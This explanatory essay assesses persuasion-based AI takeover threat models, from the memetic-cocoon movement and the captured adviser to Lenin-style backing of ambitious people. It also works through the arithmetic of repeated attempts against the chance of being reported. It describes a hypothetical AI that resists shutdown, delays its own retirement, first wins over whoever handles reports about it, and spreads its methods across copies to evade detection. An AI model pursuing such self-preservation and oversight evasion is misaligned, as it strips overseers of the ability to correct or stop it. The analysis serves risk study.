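*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes a loss of control that does not require an AI with goals of its own. In this scenario, political and religious groups use AI to find the messages that keep their members loyal and attract new members. Large groups have more money and data, so their tools improve faster. A few ideologies become stronger, their followers become harder to reason with, and society becomes worse at solving problems, including dangerous AI.

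Kokotajlo expects this to happen gradually while defences also improve, so public reasoning would get worse but not collapse. He later said it had been a mistake to use "AI takeover" in the subtitle. The tools would also work best for beliefs people already find attractive, so they would be unlikely to make a population serve a goal that no human shares.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI can influence millions of people but runs only in a large data centre, where people could switch it off. Seizing power openly would be too risky, so the AI first builds a movement that would oppose a shutdown. It offers different people different reasons to join. The most devoted get something like a religion, moderate supporters get a promise of prosperity, and cynics conclude that the AI will win anyway. The company behind the AI tolerates this because followers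 are good customers. Politicians become reluctant to act against a popular movement, and the AI gradually gains more freedom, pursuing its real goals only after that.

The essay rates how favourable conditions were to such an AI, apparently in late 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10. It gives 3 for the ability to plan, 3 for influence over people, 2 for the legitimacy of any movement around an AI, and 8 for how unthinkable it had become to shut AI down or severely restrict it. These are one writer's impressions, and AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then.

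The plan also requires AI progress to stall after an AI can lead a movement but before it can take over more directly. The essay credits Vladimir Nesov with another objection, that if many developers have capable AIs and faster routes to power exist, one of those AIs will probably try a faster route first. The essay accepts this and rates how close the world was to having a single dominant AI at only 2 out of 10.

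### The captured adviser

An AI could also earn an official's trust by being right for a long time and then abuse it, as in the earlier example of the politician and the infrastructure bill. Grigori Rasputin gained influence in a similar way. Russia's last tsar and his wife trusted him largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and he came to influence the appointment of ministers. But his influence was conspicuous, and a group of nobles murdered him in December 1916.

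*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the first targets would be the leaders of AI companies, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have built, and because their models write software that runs almost everywhere. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* concludes the opposite, because winning over a few insiders might split the company unless the AI won over all the important people at about the same time, and governments or the public could still force a shutdown. The disagreement is about whether other staff and people outside the company would notice and be able to act.

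Officials would have less chance to check an adviser's claims if events moved very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the developments of 1925 to 2025 happen within ten years, while people still think at their normal speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

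### Which steps have evidence

The table sorts the main steps of each scenario by the kind of evidence for them. An analogy means that people have done something similar or have acted the step out in a game.

| Scenario | Measured | Only analogies | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's social manipulation | AI changes opinions in conversation | Keeping a long-term plan secret, as spies do | Manipulating people better than the rest of civilisation combined |
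| Yudkowsky's AI box | None | A guard gives in after a long conversation | A guard releases a real AI when the stakes are high |
| Karnofsky's many copies | AI holds thousands of conversations at once; strangers apply for jobs posted by software | Recruits obey an employer they never meet; fraudsters hide money and property | AIs defend a base against governments |
| Kokotajlo's persuasion tools | AI raises belief in a conspiracy theory | New media strengthen ideologies, as radio did | Groups use AI to make their members' beliefs permanent |
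| The memetic cocoon | AI gets sympathisers to sign petitions; users campaign to keep a model | Movements make a leader hard to remove | An AI plans a movement over years and makes its own shutdown politically impossible |
| The captured adviser | Professionals follow wrong or slanted AI advice | A trusted adviser misleads a ruler | A leader gives an AI control that nobody can take back |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps, in which the AI persuades one person to take one action. There is no evidence for the later steps, in which influence has to become lasting control. Some of these later steps would be hard to test in advance, so the lack of evidence does not show that they are impossible.

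### How persuasive an AI could become

Some takeover scenarios based on persuasion require superpersuasion, or persuasive ability well beyond that of the most persuasive humans. Others require only the persuasive ability of a patient, competent human.

1. A good salesman gets people to do something they were already considering.
2. A charismatic leader gives people new goals, to which some of them devote their lives.
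3. A superhuman persuader has a much stronger effect than any leader in history, either by suiting the message to each of millions of people or by methods that nobody understands.
4. An AI with arbitrary control could make a person do anything the body is capable of by choosing the right words or sounds.

Current AI is probably more persuasive than a good salesman in one respect. It changed opinions on unfamiliar policies more than champion debaters did, though this advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed. Unlike a salesman, who can also offer a test drive and a discount, an AI without money can offer only its help and company.

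No experiment has tested whether an AI could match a charismatic leader's influence over followers, and it is unclear how much of such leaders' success came from persuasive skill. Many had followers who were already looking for someone like them, and their parties promoted them heavily, including with portraits in the streets. Cult leaders such as Charles Manson used drugs and control over their followers' daily lives as well as words. A few people have reorganised their lives around a chatbot, but delusional users are poorly suited to carrying out an AI's plans.

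Evidence for the higher levels is weaker still. Hypnosis, the nearest human example of a mysterious influence, depends on a willing and suggestible person, and hypnotists generally can't make people harm themselves or others. People who think arbitrary control is possible point to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make an AI system give a wrong answer. Researchers typically find these by examining the system's inner workings or testing it thousands of times, but nobody can copy a human brain and experiment on the copy, or reset a person after a failed attempt. Kokotajlo suggests that such messages might work on AIs but presumably would not work on people.

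#### The ten-word objection

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the economist Bryan Caplan said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed but raised Karnofsky's argument about numbers. Caplan replied that machines already outnumber him but do not worry him, because people build them to serve human purposes and can switch them off.

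Caplan's two answers support each other less than they seem to. His ten-word objection is about the power of words and applies to any AI, but his answer about numbers assumes that the machines do what people want, which a misaligned AI would not. He accepted that he would worry more about machines that nobody could switch off and whose goals nobody could edit.

The ten-word objection is an example of a broader argument that a narrow channel limits even a great intelligence. A chess program far stronger than any human would still lose to an average player if it had only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI limited to ten words or a five-minute chat has very few ways to persuade someone.

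This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could take control of a stranger in one short conversation, but a weaker reason to doubt that an assistant could do so with someone who uses it every day. A person who reads an AI's messages for an hour a day, at 240 words a minute, reads more than five million words in a year, and the AI can learn from the person's replies what works. Long exposure may still not be enough. In the field experiment with a chatbot platform, eight weeks of hidden arguments barely moved opinions, although those arguments were short and rare.

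#### Persuasion and mathematics

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that AI will surpass people in mathematics long before it surpasses them in persuasion. Persuading others has long helped humans survive and have children, so this skill has had far more opportunity to evolve than mathematical ability. People have presumably evolved to resist persuasion too, as Mercier argues. Events so far fit the prediction. AI has proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while its effect on opinions is only about 1.5 times that of elite debaters.

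People disagree about superpersuasion partly because they define it differently. Some who take it seriously include blackmail, bribery and deception, while many sceptics think only of arguments. Criminals already get people to do terrible things by combining threats, money and lies. An AI that did the same would not need superhuman eloquence, but it would need something to threaten or pay people with.

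### Whether dictators act only through words

Dictators seem to show that communication is enough to gain power, since they do very little of the physical work themselves. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Stalin got an atomic bomb by telling other people to build it. If one man's words could achieve that, the argument goes, a more intelligent AI's words could too.

The usual reply is that dictators command institutions. An officer who receives an order from the ruler expects pay and promotion if he obeys, and arrest by other officers if he refuses. The same order from a stranger would have no effect. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu still had his title, his microphone and state television when a crowd in Bucharest began to boo his speech on 21 December 1989. But the army changed sides the next day, and soldiers shot him on 25 December after a brief trial. The Rwandan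 station RTLM also depended on an army, which made its promises and threats believable.

However, institutions depend partly on what people expect of one another. Each officer obeys because he expects the others to obey, so a message that changed everyone's expectations at once could transfer power without changing anyone's loyalties. This is why coup plotters often seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. An AI could try the same bluff with forged orders and fake calls. But people would have to believe the bluff long enough to act on it, and officers could check by telephoning one another, as Ukrainian soldiers could have done after the fake Zelenskyy video.

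The dictator argument shows that someone who already controls an institution can exercise power through words alone, but it does not explain how an AI would gain that control.

### Lenin and "slightly super" persuasion

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could repeat what human revolutionaries have done. It would pick ambitious people, help them all seek power, and give the most help to those who made progress. The AI would need only about as much skill as history's best political operators, and no mass following at first.

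The essay responds to a friend of its author, who argued that power resembles an efficient market. The friend's reasoning was that others would already be using any easy way to gain power, and that people who notice a new method adapt and push back. The essay's main counterexample is Lenin, who failed for years before the First World War gave him an opportunity. The essay answers the objection that Lenin was lucky by arguing that an AI could also wait for an opportunity, that Lenin's writings explain how to destabilise a society, and that AI may itself cause crises through unemployment.

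Lenin's career gives the sceptic considerable support. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. The tsar fell about two months later, without Lenin's help. The German government then let him travel home across Germany because it wanted Russia out of the war. In November, armed workers and soldiers seized the capital for his party, the Bolsheviks. The party won only about a quarter of the vote in the election that followed, and in January 1918 it dissolved the elected assembly by force. Lenin's persuasive skill mattered greatly within his party and among the soldiers, but he never persuaded most of the country.

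The essay also argues that dictators can't owe everything to luck, because an open and systematic desire for power is rare in the population and common among dictators. This difference shows that ambition helps, but each ambitious person's chance could still be tiny. If one adult in 1,000 has such an ambition, a country with 100 million adults has 100,000 such people. Even if the next dictator is certain to be one of them, their average chance of becoming that dictator is one in 100,000.

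An AI that backed 300 of these people at random would have a 0.3% chance of including the winner. If its help made each of them 100 times as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to 30%. The plan therefore depends on how much the AI's help would improve a person's chances, which nobody has measured. The AI would also have to keep 300 ambitious people from exposing it, and then control the winner, a new dictator with an army who might decide that the AI was no longer useful.

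### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

People often argue that a misaligned AI needs to succeed only once, so even a small chance of success is dangerous if the AI can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

The risk of being reported also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of leading to a report, the chance that none of the 300 attempts is reported is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

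An AI that people would shut down after the first report must succeed before anyone reports it. Suppose that each attempt at persuasion has a 1% chance of success, a 2% chance of being reported and a 97% chance of neither. The AI would then succeed before being reported in 1/(1 + 2), or one third, of cases. Making more attempts cannot raise this figure, because each one could lead to a report as well as to success. The AI can improve its odds only by becoming more convincing or arousing less suspicion. If people ignored the first two reports and acted on the third, its chance of success would rise to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

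This is only a rough guide to real cases, because a report may not lead anyone to the AI behind the message. A successful deception can also be discovered later, as the Arup fraud was, and a victim who has lost only a password can change it.

#### Copies that share a method

Copies of one AI may all use the same approach. If they do, their attempts are not independent. In the extreme case, a method works either on almost everybody or on nobody. If there is a 1% chance that it works, 300 copies using it have about a 1% chance of success, while 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance. Using ten unrelated methods, each with a 1% chance of working, would raise the copies' chance to about 10%.

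Reports would also come in clusters, because a deception that people recognise might produce hundreds in a day, while one they don't recognise might produce none. Copies can learn from one another's successes, as the agents in the UK test did when they found the notes an earlier agent had left. But a developer who catches one copy can search the records of all the others for the same method.

#### Plans with several steps

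A takeover requires several successes in order, such as winning over an employee, getting access to servers, hiding there and recruiting more people. Suppose a plan has five steps and the AI can retry each one until someone reports it. If its chance of succeeding before someone reports it is one third at each step, its chance of completing all five is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. If its chance at each step were 90%, its chance of completing all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

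A plan with many steps may be hopeless if people often report the AI, but quite promising if they rarely suspect it. Early successes could also make later steps easier, for instance if the first person the AI wins over is the one who handles reports about it.

### Shock, delay, resources and power

How much persuasion an AI needs depends on what it is trying to achieve. Causing a shock is the easiest goal, because one false message can be enough. The fake Associated Press tweet moved the American stock market within three minutes, but prices recovered almost as fast. The AI gains nothing lasting from a shock unless it has prepared a way to exploit the disruption.

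Delaying a response is harder but may be more useful. If a company is considering whether to retire or investigate a model, the AI may need to create only enough doubt, or enough unhappy customers, to make the company wait, without convincing everyone that it is safe. Users of GPT-4o delayed its retirement by six months without any planning by the model. A delay matters most if the AI improves in the meantime. If its abilities doubled every four months, they would almost triple in six.

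An AI can also gain resources through messages, since human fraudsters take billions of dollars a year that way. The Arup thieves got $25.6 million. If a powerful AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that would pay for about 1,170 chips for a year. These could be enough to run many copies of an AI, though a leading developer uses far more. To spend the money, the AI would still need a person or company to act for it.

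Holding power is much harder than any of these, because people have to keep obeying while opponents who know what is happening try to stop them. Persuasion by itself seems poorly suited to this, and Lenin used an army and a secret police instead. In the study of AI and expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded after about ten months, so an AI that relied on people's support would have to keep renewing it.

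Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI would do with power if it still needed humans to run the economy. Someone suggests in reply that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, get people to build robots that could replace them, and then take over. Bostrom's and Karnofsky's scenarios also end with the AI controlling machines or weapons. In these accounts, the AI uses persuasion to survive and grow until it controls physical machines, which it then uses to hold power.

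### How developers and governments treat persuasion

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations. The company also told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants.

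Google DeepMind (March 2026) called the threshold "exploratory" and described a study of AI manipulation. The researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to an AI with more or less explicit steering, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. They wanted to learn how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still includes a threshold for manipulation. It classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning a danger from people who use the model to cause harm. For misalignment, the framework tracks stealth, the model's awareness of its own situation and its ability to do AI research. A misaligned AI that was very persuasive but average in these respects might therefore not reach any of the misalignment thresholds.

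Google DeepMind must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level before it externally releases a model that reaches the manipulation threshold. The framework does not require this before the company's own staff use the model, although in the captured-adviser scenario those staff are among the first people the AI would try to influence. Other parts of the framework cover high-risk internal use, but they depend on the thresholds for AI research and misalignment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

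OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, keeping biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to the superhuman persuader described above. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures are aimed mainly at customers and would do less about a model that tried to persuade people for reasons of its own.

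The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 likewise discusses manipulation mainly as something malicious people do with AI, and treats loss of control over AI separately. It concluded that in experiments, AI-generated content could change beliefs about as well as human-written content, but that manipulation with AI was not yet widespread. It also judged that AI systems were not capable enough to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant ways. The study in which AI out-persuaded expert humans came out later that year.
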